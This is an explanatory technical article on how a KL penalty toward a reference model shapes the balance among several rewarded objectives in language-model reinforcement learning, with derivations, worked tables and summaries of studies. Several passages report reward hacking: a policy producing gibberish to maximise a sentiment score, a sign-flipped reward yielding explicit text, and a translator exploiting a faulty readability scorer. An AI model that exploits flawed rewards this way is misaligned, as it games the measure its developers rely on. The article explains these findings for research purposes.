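# Can a KL penalty toward a reference model keep a language model's objectives in balance?

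## The penalty, the problem and the comparison with organizations

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model. Engineers apply it during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical score for each, and changes so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most popular way of restraining this stage and says that most implementations include it as of 2026.

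Developers usually want a model's answers to have several qualities, such as being correct, short and harmless. Reinforcement learning can improve one of these qualities while the others decline. The KL penalty was invented to solve other problems, but it looks like a safeguard for the balance because it keeps the model close to an earlier version whose answers had all of these qualities to some degree.

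### The order of training

Training normally starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate examples of the task done well, and finally reinforcement learning.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues followed this order at OpenAI to build a model that summarizes Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They took pretrained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on posts that the original posters had summarized. Hired labelers then compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one. The researchers used about 64,000 such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a post and a summary and returns a higher number the more likely a labeler is to prefer that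 summary. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score well with the reward model. Human judges preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training.

The model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The reference model in this case was the supervised summarizer. The policy started as a copy of it, so the penalty was zero at the first step.

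Each goal has its own reward, but the training algorithm takes a single number, so the rewards are usually combined in a weighted sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the common form, with fixed weights that add up to 1. Suppose correctness has weight 0.7 and brevity 0.3. A response that scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.4 on brevity receives 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. A response that scores 0.75 on both receives the same reward, so the training signal doesn't favor the even response over the lopsided one.

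### What the penalty measures

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one full and one brief. The reference model gives each with probability 0.5. After some training, the policy gives the full answer with probability 0.9 and the brief one with probability 0.1. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, then average these logarithms using the policy's probabilities as weights:

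KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

A divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. A real model has an enormous number of possible responses, but the general formula, given in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), is the same sum with more terms.

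KL divergence is not symmetric. Weighting by the reference model's probabilities and putting them on top of the ratio gives 0.511 nats for the same example. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own outputs, while the forward KL averages over the reference model's. The two differ most when the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model still gives. If the policy never gives the brief answer, the reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but the forward KL is infinite. The names vary between papers. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses them as above, but *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) calls the policy-to-reference direction "forward", so it is safer to identify the direction from the formula than from the name.

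The training objective is then:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat of departure from the reference model, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. At β = 0.1, the penalty for shifting from 50/50 to 90/10 is 0.037 units of reward, and the shift improves the objective if it raises the expected reward by more than that. The policy that maximizes this objective is the reference model reweighted by reward, and the reweighting is weaker when β is larger.

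Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. The algorithm therefore subtracts β times the logarithm of each sampled response's probability ratio from that response's reward. Averaged over many samples, the subtraction comes to β times the KL divergence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) splits the subtraction into two effects. One favours responses that are likely under the reference model, and therefore fluent, and the other encourages variety by favouring responses that are unlikely under the current policy. Neither effect depends directly on correctness, brevity or any other goal; a goal affects the penalty only through the probabilities that the reference model gives to responses that serve it.

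Setting β does not determine how far the policy moves from the reference model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. They kept β fixed for their summarization tasks, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For two tasks of continuing a story in a given style, they instead set a target KL divergence, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for vivid description, and adjusted β during training. They raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update.

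### Why researchers introduced it

The KL penalty predates chat models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks to write melodies and to generate drug-like molecules. Networks trained only on existing tunes produced music that wandered without a theme. Rules of music theory could add structure, but no list of rules captures what makes a melody good, and a network trained on rewards alone can overwrite what it learned from data. The researchers therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the KL divergence from it, so that the rules could correct particular faults while the network kept most of what it had learned about music.

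Ziegler and colleagues brought the KL penalty to large pretrained language models and gave several reasons for using it. First, it helps keep the output varied. Second, it helps keep the output close to the reference model's, which was much like the text the reward model had learned to score from human judgments. The reward model's scores are unreliable on very different text, and reinforcement learning reinforces high-scoring text even when the score is wrong. Third, in the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

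They also ran the experiment without the KL penalty, using a sentiment classifier in place of the human judges. The policy reached a mean score equivalent to 99.97% positive, but its text was gibberish, such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The output was still gibberish when they added a bonus for variety. The penalty had evidently done more than add variety, and the resemblance to natural language came from the reference model.

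A programming error in the same project shows even more clearly that the penalty can keep a model's prose natural without stopping it from pursuing the opposite of the intended goal. The error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to continue any opening with fluent, sexually explicit text.

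Stiennon and colleagues later reduced the reasons to two: the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a recent survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), lists three: preventing reward exploitation, maintaining diversity, and making the optimization problem well-posed. None of these lists includes balance among several rewarded goals. The closest precedent is using the penalty to protect coherence and topicality, which the reward left out and the reference model was supposed to supply.

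*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates the penalty's effect with a two-dimensional drawing, in which the pretrained model is a distribution with several separate clusters and the reward pushes it to the right. As the penalty coefficient approaches zero, the policy concentrates where the reward is high and the original structure disappears. The drawing makes it plausible that the penalty could also keep several rewarded goals in proportion, but it doesn't test this, because it has only one reward and its clusters don't represent objectives.

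### Objective collapse and two things that resemble it

Objective collapse occurs when training ends up optimizing one objective almost exclusively and neglecting the others. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) give an example in *MO-GRPO*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Their baseline algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the rest. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% afterwards. Readability scores improved, while the accuracy score fell from 0.69 to 0.62. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in only 33.2% of comparisons.

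The two rewards had equal weight in the sum but not equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues prove that under GRPO a reward's correlation with the training signal depends on how much that reward varies across responses. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so in effect the policy trains almost entirely on the second reward. Their training objective includes a KL term, but its effect depends on β, so the case shows what the problem is but can't settle whether a suitable penalty would have prevented it.

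The case is also not a clean example of collapse, because the readability scorer was faulty and rewarded text that was not in Chinese at all. When the researchers added a heavy deduction for non-Chinese output, the same algorithm produced it only 1.2% of the time, and the judge's preference for the trained model rose to 71.5%. They describe the original failure as reward hacking, which means exploiting a reward that does not measure what its designers intended. Reward hacking can happen with a single reward, as with the 99.97% positive gibberish, where there was no second goal to crowd out. Collapse can happen even when two rewards are both accurate, if their sum is higher when the model pursues one of them than when it pursues both. Repairing the scorer is a reasonable way to distinguish the two, because if the neglected goal recovers, the faulty scorer caused most of the problem.

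A milder result from the same work is closer to a pure conflict between objectives. The researchers trained a Llama model on general instructions with one reward for overall quality and another for staying close to the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the quality score from 5.26 to 5.56, but the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.37, even though a rule that compares two lengths leaves little to exploit. The balance shifted toward quality but was far from collapsing, and the quality model's known preference for long answers makes even this example less clear.

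Mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs, is a separate failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a policy that narrows to a small region of possible outputs, each of which scores well, so checking responses individually doesn't reveal the problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing expected reward itself, which would explain why it persists under careful tuning. It describes a strong KL penalty as a common remedy, but notes that several earlier works identify excessive KL pressure as one cause.

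Evidence that a KL penalty preserves diversity does not by itself show that it preserves a mix of goals, because a model can keep either one without the other. A translator that always gives the same accurate, readable Chinese version of an English sentence still meets both objectives, accuracy and readability, even though its output has no variety. If it instead returned a hundred different English paraphrases, its output would be varied but it would no longer be translating.

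### The comparison with organizations

The reference model is meant to work somewhat like what organizational researchers call an imprint, a feature that an organization acquires in a formative period, usually its founding, and keeps after conditions change. For example, the founders of a lender that aims to serve poor households but must also cover its costs may write the social purpose into its charter and hire people who believe in it. If commercial pressure grows later, the lender may move toward richer clients, which outsiders would call mission drift, or the imprint may hold it to both aims. The reference model corresponds to the founding, the reward to the later pressure, and β to the strength of the imprint. The correspondence is loose, because an engineer can set β to any value before a run begins, while founders can't choose the strength of an imprint this way. Field studies are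 needed to establish whether imprints do hold organizations to both aims, and the analogy can't be used to settle the equivalent question for language models.

An experiment can test whether a KL penalty keeps a language model's objectives in balance. Developers can sample many responses from the reference model and record what share serves each objective, then train policies at several values of β and sample again. The results will show whether the mix stays near the reference model's and how much reward the developers forgo to keep it there. The developers also need to decide whether they want that mix. If 80% of the reference model's responses serve one goal and they want an even split, a penalty that keeps the mix unchanged will preserve the wrong balance.

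## How the coefficient sets the mix of objectives, in theory

For any reward, reference model and β, exactly one policy maximizes the training objective, and a short formula describes it. Developers can use the formula to work out the optimal mix of responses for a given β, though training may not reach that mix.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving response y, ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is then the sum, over all responses, of

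π(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/ref(y))]

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can only give one response more often by giving another less often. At the best policy no such transfer raises the objective, which means that a little extra probability is worth the same on every response. Differentiating the objective gives this marginal value:

r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/ref(y)) − β = c

Here c is a constant, the same for every response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) carries out this step with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual device for maximizing under a constraint. Rearranging shows that ln(π(y)/ref(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the optimal policy, π*:

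π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reaches the same result without calculus by rewriting the objective of any policy π as β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the only maximizer. Training with a KL penalty therefore aims to match a fixed target, defined partly by the reference model.

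Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

π*(A)/π*(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The odds formula also works for kinds of response, such as full answers and brief ones, if every response of a kind earns the same reward. Shifting probability among responses with equal rewards would increase the penalty without increasing the reward, so their proportions stay as they were in the reference model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this to treat each kind of response as a single unit. If rewards vary within a kind, the formula must use the average of the exponential over its responses, and at a small β the few with the highest rewards dominate that average.

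When the reward gap is zero, the odds stay the same as in the reference model, however small β is. Any other gap multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward option by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β.

### Two kinds of response

Suppose the reference model gives two kinds of response equally often, and the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The reference odds of the first kind are 1, so the optimal odds are exp(1/β). The table lists the results for four values of β, along with the KL divergence and the penalty.

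| β | Favoured kind | Other kind | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.72 | 80% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The β that keeps a chosen mix equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the desired odds. With a reward gap of 1, an 80/20 split has odds of 4, so β must be 1/ln 4, or about 0.72. Keeping the second kind at 10% requires a β of 0.46, and keeping it at 1% requires 0.22. At β = 0.1, one of the values that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarization, the reward gap must be no larger than 0.14 for the second kind to keep a fifth of the responses.

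*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to explain why trained models lose variety. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. The paper is about variety rather than balance among objectives, but the arithmetic is the same when the two responses serve different goals. A model that loses one of the goals this way is correctly optimizing its training objective.

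### Why giving up an objective is cheap

The table also shows that the penalty is lower at β = 0.1 than at β = 1, even though the second kind of response has almost disappeared, because the KL divergence has an upper limit here. A policy that gives only the first kind has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, as with the full and brief answers earlier. The divergence can exceed this only if the policy also changes which responses it gives within that kind.

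Dropping the second kind raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. At β = 0.1 the penalty for this is 0.07, about a seventh of the gain. At β = 0.72 the penalty would be 0.5, which cancels the gain, and an 80/20 split does better than either an even split or dropping the second kind. The divergence also grows slowly with the number of alternatives. If the reference model had a hundred equally likely kinds of response and the policy kept only one, the divergence would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

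The optimal policy never drops a kind completely, because the exponential of a finite number is always above zero. For any finite reward gap, once a kind is rare enough, removing the rest of it would add more penalty than reward. This protection has little practical value, because at β = 0.01 the second kind's probability is about 4 in 10^44, and nobody would ever see an example of it.

Forward KL has the same weakness to a lesser degree. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under a forward KL penalty the optimal probability of y is β × ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the even case, the favoured kind gets 71% at β = 1, close to its share under reverse KL. At β = 0.1 it gets 95%, which leaves the other kind almost 5%, compared with 0.005% under reverse KL. At small values of β, the other kind's share falls roughly in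 proportion to β under forward KL but exponentially under reverse KL.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general bound for forward KL. The favoured strategy's share is at least 1 − ε once the reward gap divided by β reaches (1 − the strategy's reference share)/ε. If the strategy's reference share is 50% and the reward gap is 1, a β of 0.02 is small enough to bring its share to 99%. Under reverse KL, a β of 0.22 is small enough. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of training with noisy rewards, where a forward KL term acts on the total probability of bad answers. Any positive coefficient stops bad answers from taking over completely, but their share can approach 100% as the coefficient approaches zero.

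### A response that serves both objectives

Real responses often serve several goals partially, so a more realistic example includes a compromise response. Response A scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.7 on both. The reference model produces each one a third of the time. With weights of 0.8 on the first objective and 0.2 on the second, the rewards are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C.

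| Policy | A | B | C | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| β = 1 | 41% | 22% | 37% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.1 | 73% | 0.2% | 27% | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.01 | 99.995% | almost 0 | 0.005% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two columns give the expected score on each objective. At β = 1, the first score rises by 0.10 and the second falls by 0.08. At β = 0.1, the second score has fallen by two thirds from its original value, and nearly all of the rest comes from the compromise response. At β = 0.01, the second score has collapsed, although the second objective still carries a fifth of the weight in the reward.

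No value of β makes C the most common response. As β falls, a response's share grows as long as its reward is above the policy's average reward. C's reward is 0.7, and the average reaches 0.7 when β falls to about 0.37, where C's share peaks at 39%. Below that, C's share shrinks as A's grows. A developer who wants mostly compromises can't get them by adjusting the penalty alone.

Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the rewards 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.7 for C, so C is now the best response. The model produces C 71% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01, which brings both objectives up to 0.70. A weak penalty therefore concentrates the policy on the response with the highest total reward. That response can be balanced, depending on the weights and on which responses exist. In this example, A overtakes C once the first objective's weight passes 0.7.

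### The same β in different runs

The optimal policy depends on rewards only after they are divided by β. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth, and multiplying both the rewards and β by ten leaves the policy unchanged. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* divides the penalty coefficient by the reward scale and works with that ratio alone. A β of 0.1 ties the policy strongly to the reference model when rewards differ by hundredths, but very weakly when they differ by whole units. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect.

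Adding an objective to the weighted sum can change the ratio between the two kinds even if β stays the same. In the even case at β = 0.1, the favoured kind leads by 1 on the only objective, and its odds are about 22,000 to 1. If the developers add a second objective on which the two kinds score equally, and give each objective a weight of 0.5, the total gap falls to 0.5. The odds fall to about 148 to 1, because the KL penalty is now twice as strong relative to the reward gap.

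Reward models trained on human comparisons commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model. As Raheja and Pochhi define it, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward. A gap of 1 means that people prefer the first response 73% of the time. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and β = 1, the optimal policy also gives the first response 73% of the time, matching the split in people's preferences. At β = 0.1, it gives that response 99.995% of the time. With no penalty, the minority's preferred response disappears, which Raheja and Pochhi call "preference collapse".

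Repeated training also weakens the KL penalty's effect if developers replace the reference model between runs. Suppose they train to the optimum, take the result as the new reference model, and train again with the same reward and the same β. The second run multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) once more. After m rounds, the policy is the same as after a single run from the original reference model with β/m. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* uses this equivalence to compare its rounds. Although no single round looks severe, ten rounds at β = 1 turn an even split into 99.995%, exactly as one round at β = 0.1 does.

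For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β to meet it. With a fixed target, the split doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, because β rises and falls with them. In the even case, a target of 0.19 nats leads to an 80/20 split whatever the size of the gap. The targets in those tasks were 6 and 10 nats, many times the 0.69 nats needed to stop producing one of two equally common kinds entirely.

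### When the weights turn out to be wrong

The weights in the sum are a guess about what users will want, and different users may want different things. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, studies this problem for a prompt with a finite number of possible responses, each with a score on every criterion. Developers train the model on one set of weights, but users later judge it by another set, under which a different response is best. Gans proves that if the coefficient is small enough, the trained model scores lower on the users' weights than a system that first learns those weights and then picks the best response. This is because the trained model almost always gives the response that was best under the training weights.

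An ideal selector of this kind outscores any model that sometimes gives a response other than the best one, including the reference model and models trained with a strong penalty. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that training made the model worse.

In the three-response example, suppose the developers train on weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but users want the reverse. Under the users' weights, B is the best response, worth 0.8, and the reference model averages 0.57. The trained model averages 0.52 at β = 1, 0.34 at β = 0.1 and 0.20 at β = 0.01, so training does harm at all three settings, and does more as β gets smaller. If users instead weigh the two objectives equally, the trained model averages 0.574 at β = 1, slightly above the reference model's 0.567, but falls to 0.554 at β = 0.1 and 0.50 at β = 0.01. So when the developers' weights are only moderately wrong, training can still help slightly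 if the penalty is strong, but do harm if it is weak.

Gans also proves a result in favour of training. If the reward correctly measures what users want, and their wants don't change, the trained model is at least as good as the reference model at every value of the coefficient. Staying close to the reference model then has drawbacks but no benefit. Based on both results, he recommends keeping a broadly capable model when users' priorities may shift, and using a scorer, which is easy to change, to choose among several of its responses. He recommends a larger coefficient as a precaution if generating several responses is too slow or expensive.

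### What the formula leaves out

All of these results assume a policy that can represent any distribution and an optimizer that finds the exact maximum. Real training meets neither assumption, so the predictions can be off in either direction.

An imperfect optimizer may preserve more of a neglected objective than the formula predicts. The rewritten objective above implies that a policy's shortfall from the maximum is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. Getting within ε of the maximum is therefore the same as getting within ε/β nats of the optimal policy, as *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. When β is small, a policy can score nearly perfectly with a mix quite different from the optimal one. In the even case at β = 0.001, the optimal share of the second kind is e^−1000. A policy that still gives the second kind 1% of the time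 falls only 0.01 short of the maximum, and training could easily stop there.

Training dynamics can also make the mix more lopsided than the formula predicts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses gradient ascent on expected reward, where each outcome's update is proportional to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more common one receives the larger update and becomes even more common relative to the other, whereas under the odds formula their ratio would not change. The theorem covers expected reward without a KL term, and the paper describes the penalty as a counterforce that developers must tune carefully. If a run ends before the penalty has offset this effect, the model could lose an objective that the optimal policy would have kept.

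*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms, including GRPO, optimize only an approximation of this objective. The β in a configuration file may therefore not have quite the effect that the same value has in the formula.

The mix also depends on which distributions the policy can represent. GX-Chen and colleagues show this by fitting simple distributions to a target with more than one peak. A single bell curve fitted with reverse KL settles on one peak and misses the rest, while a distribution with a separate probability for each outcome can reproduce them all. A language model can represent many mixes for a single prompt. However, it uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that shifts the mix on one prompt can also shift it on others where the rewards gave no reason to change it.

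## When the reference model already favours one objective

In most of the examples so far, the reference model gave each kind of response equally often. Real reference models rarely do, because their training text contains far more of some kinds of writing than of others. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite earlier work in which language models often assigned more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion on a question. The KL penalty can preserve this imbalance.

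### A 90/10 split

Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses serve objective A and 10% serve objective B, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A. The odds formula then gives the optimal policy's odds as 9 × exp(reward gap / β). The table gives B's share of the optimal policy's responses.

| β | A earns 1 more | Equal rewards | B earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 10% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 10% | 45% |
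| 0.455 | 1.2% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 10% | 99.96% |

With equal rewards, the optimal split stays at 90/10 whatever the value of β, so a developer cannot correct the model's neglect of B by weakening the penalty. For an even split, B's reward must exceed A's by β × ln 9, or about 2.2β. If B's reward is higher by 1, the split is even at β = 1/ln 9, or about 0.455.

The even split is also hard to maintain, because the reward gap varies between prompts while β usually stays the same. At β = 0.455, B's share is 25% on a prompt where its reward lead is 0.5, 50% where the lead is 1, and 90% where it is 2.

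GX-Chen and colleagues tested the condition for an even split in a small simulation with two good answers. The more common answer earned 0.75 and the rarer one earned 1, and the natural logarithms of their reference probabilities were about −4.05 and −5.95. Under the condition, the two answers should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the policy favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10. When the more common answer earns the lower reward, β determines which answer the policy favours, and only one value of β makes them equally likely.

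The penalty is also lopsided. A policy that gives only A has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, from the reference model. The divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, for a policy that gives only B, and 0.51 nats for an even split. The penalty for an even split is therefore almost five times the penalty for dropping B.

At small β, however, a large reward gap easily outweighs even a strong preference in the reference model, because the reward lead B needs grows only with the logarithm of the odds. If the reference model's split is 99/1 in favour of A, B needs a lead of 4.6β to become equally likely, which is 0.46 at β = 0.1. But under reverse KL, a response that the reference model never gives stays at zero probability, however high its reward.

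*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse because every response the reference model can give keeps some probability, but that probability can be as small as B's 0.0005% in the table.

A reference model that is almost certain of its choices can also disrupt training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment with a reference policy learned from demonstrations. The researchers fixed the policy's average action, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and reduced the policy's variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL terms and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or stopped. The experiment did not involve language models, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

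### Equal rewards in practice

Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics and code, where an automatic checker typically gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that correct answers then keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, whichever direction of KL is used. They add that more exploration would not change this, because it follows from the objective itself.

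Actual training can make the imbalance worse. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally as long as the format was right. Before this training, the model favoured 1. Across several random seeds and values of β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1. The optimal policy would have kept the original ratio, so the training process must have removed the other number. This fits the earlier point that gradient ascent gives the larger update to the more common of two equally good outcomes.

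Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found a similar narrowing in models whose pretraining data they controlled. They trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked solutions. One set, TinyGSM, used Python functions, another used code between special tags, and the third used ordinary prose, so the researchers could tell which set a model was imitating. They then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

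The 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets came to produce almost nothing but Python functions during the first pass through the questions, when accuracy also rose fastest. The odds formula predicts less concentration, because every correct answer earns the same reward. A format should almost disappear only on questions that the reference model never answers correctly in that format.

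The format the model initially favoured did not always become dominant. In one run, 62% of the initial solutions used tagged code and 28% used Python functions, yet Python functions came to dominate. The researchers then doubled the amount of tagged code in pretraining. The initial mix was similar and Python functions were still more accurate, but tagged code became dominant and the final accuracy was lower. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three sets, prose became dominant, although it was the least common format at the start and Python functions were more accurate. A developer therefore can't predict which format will dominate from the initial shares, even when the accuracies are also known.

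With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 preserved some prose solutions, while 0.001 gave much the same result as no penalty. The stronger penalty did not noticeably reduce accuracy on a single attempt. The share of questions that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts held steady under the stronger penalty but fell slightly under the weaker one. With GRPO, however, the model converged on one format even at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their GRPO code applied the penalty in the loss, whereas their PPO code subtracted it from the reward.

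They also tried expert iteration, which collects the model's correct solutions, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats. The mix of formats shifted only slightly, perhaps because each round restarted from the original model, but accuracy was lower. For one model it stayed below 45% after three rounds, compared with 60% under PPO. The study tested formats rather than objectives, and all the formats served a single reward. But it shows that a small penalty can fail to preserve a mix even when the reward does not directly favour any part of it.

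### A perfect reward model does not remove the lean

Xiao and colleagues show that a reference model's lean matters even when the reward model is accurate, so better data about people's preferences would not correct it. They compare the trained policy with a standard they call preference matching, in which the model gives each response as often as people prefer it. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, the model should suggest coffee 70% of the time. They intend this standard for questions of opinion or taste, which have no single correct answer.

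At β = 1, with a reward model that captures people's preferences exactly, the trained model's preference between two responses is the reference model's preference multiplied by people's, rescaled to add up to 1. The trained model therefore matches people's preferences only if the reference model favours neither response. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, and the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. The products are 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for tea, so the trained model suggests coffee 95% of the time. If the reference model instead suggests tea 90% of the time, the products are 0.07 and 0.27, and the trained model suggests coffee only 21% of the time.

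Xiao and colleagues then worked out which penalty would make the optimal policy match preferences exactly. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, it adds the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, to the expected reward, with a fixed coefficient of 1 and no reference model. This is equivalent to a KL penalty at β = 1 toward a model that gives every possible response with equal probability.

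The pure version failed on real text because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reference model had been keeping them out. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to its own text. For OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was about 2,340 with the pure version and about 7 with a KL penalty. They therefore used a compromise that applies the entropy term where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and the usual KL penalty where it is below. This brings back some dependence on the reference model, because a minority response below the threshold is still subject to the original bias.

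They tested the compromise on a public dataset of human preferences. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and calculated how strongly the trained model favoured one over the other. They measured the KL divergence between this preference and the reward model's, and averaged the results. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this preference-matching divergence fell from 2.23 with the usual penalty to 1.57 with the compromise. On OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

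Response length makes these improvements hard to interpret. The average response grew from 108 tokens to 254 on Llama-2-7B, and from 110 to 229 on OPT-1.3B. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. When two responses differ in length, the model can therefore appear to favour the shorter one overwhelmingly, regardless of content. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain why the reference model's preferences were so often close to 0% or 100%. Average lengths in several of their settings were 256 or 257, which suggests that most responses hit a length limit. If so, the responses in each pair would be closer in length, and the divergence could fall without the model matching people's opinions any better. The mathematical result doesn't depend on this experiment, but the size of the practical benefit remains uncertain.

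### Changing the type of divergence

Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing reverse KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. The f-divergences, which include both directions of KL, compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. With any of them, the reference model's probability still multiplies a term that depends on the reward. Most alternatives also introduce a new distortion, failing to match preferences even at β = 1 with an even reference model. In the earlier example with an even reference model, forward KL gave the favoured kind 71% instead of the 73% that matched people's preferences.

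Forward KL softens the effect of a reward gap. In the 90/10 example at β = 0.1, if B's reward is higher by 1, B gets 91% under forward KL and 99.96% under reverse KL. If A's reward is higher by 1, B keeps 0.9% under forward KL and 0.0005% under reverse KL. Forward KL can also give probability to a response that the reference model never produces, if its reward is higher than that of every response the reference model does produce and β is small enough. But if A and B have the same reward, the split is still 90/10.

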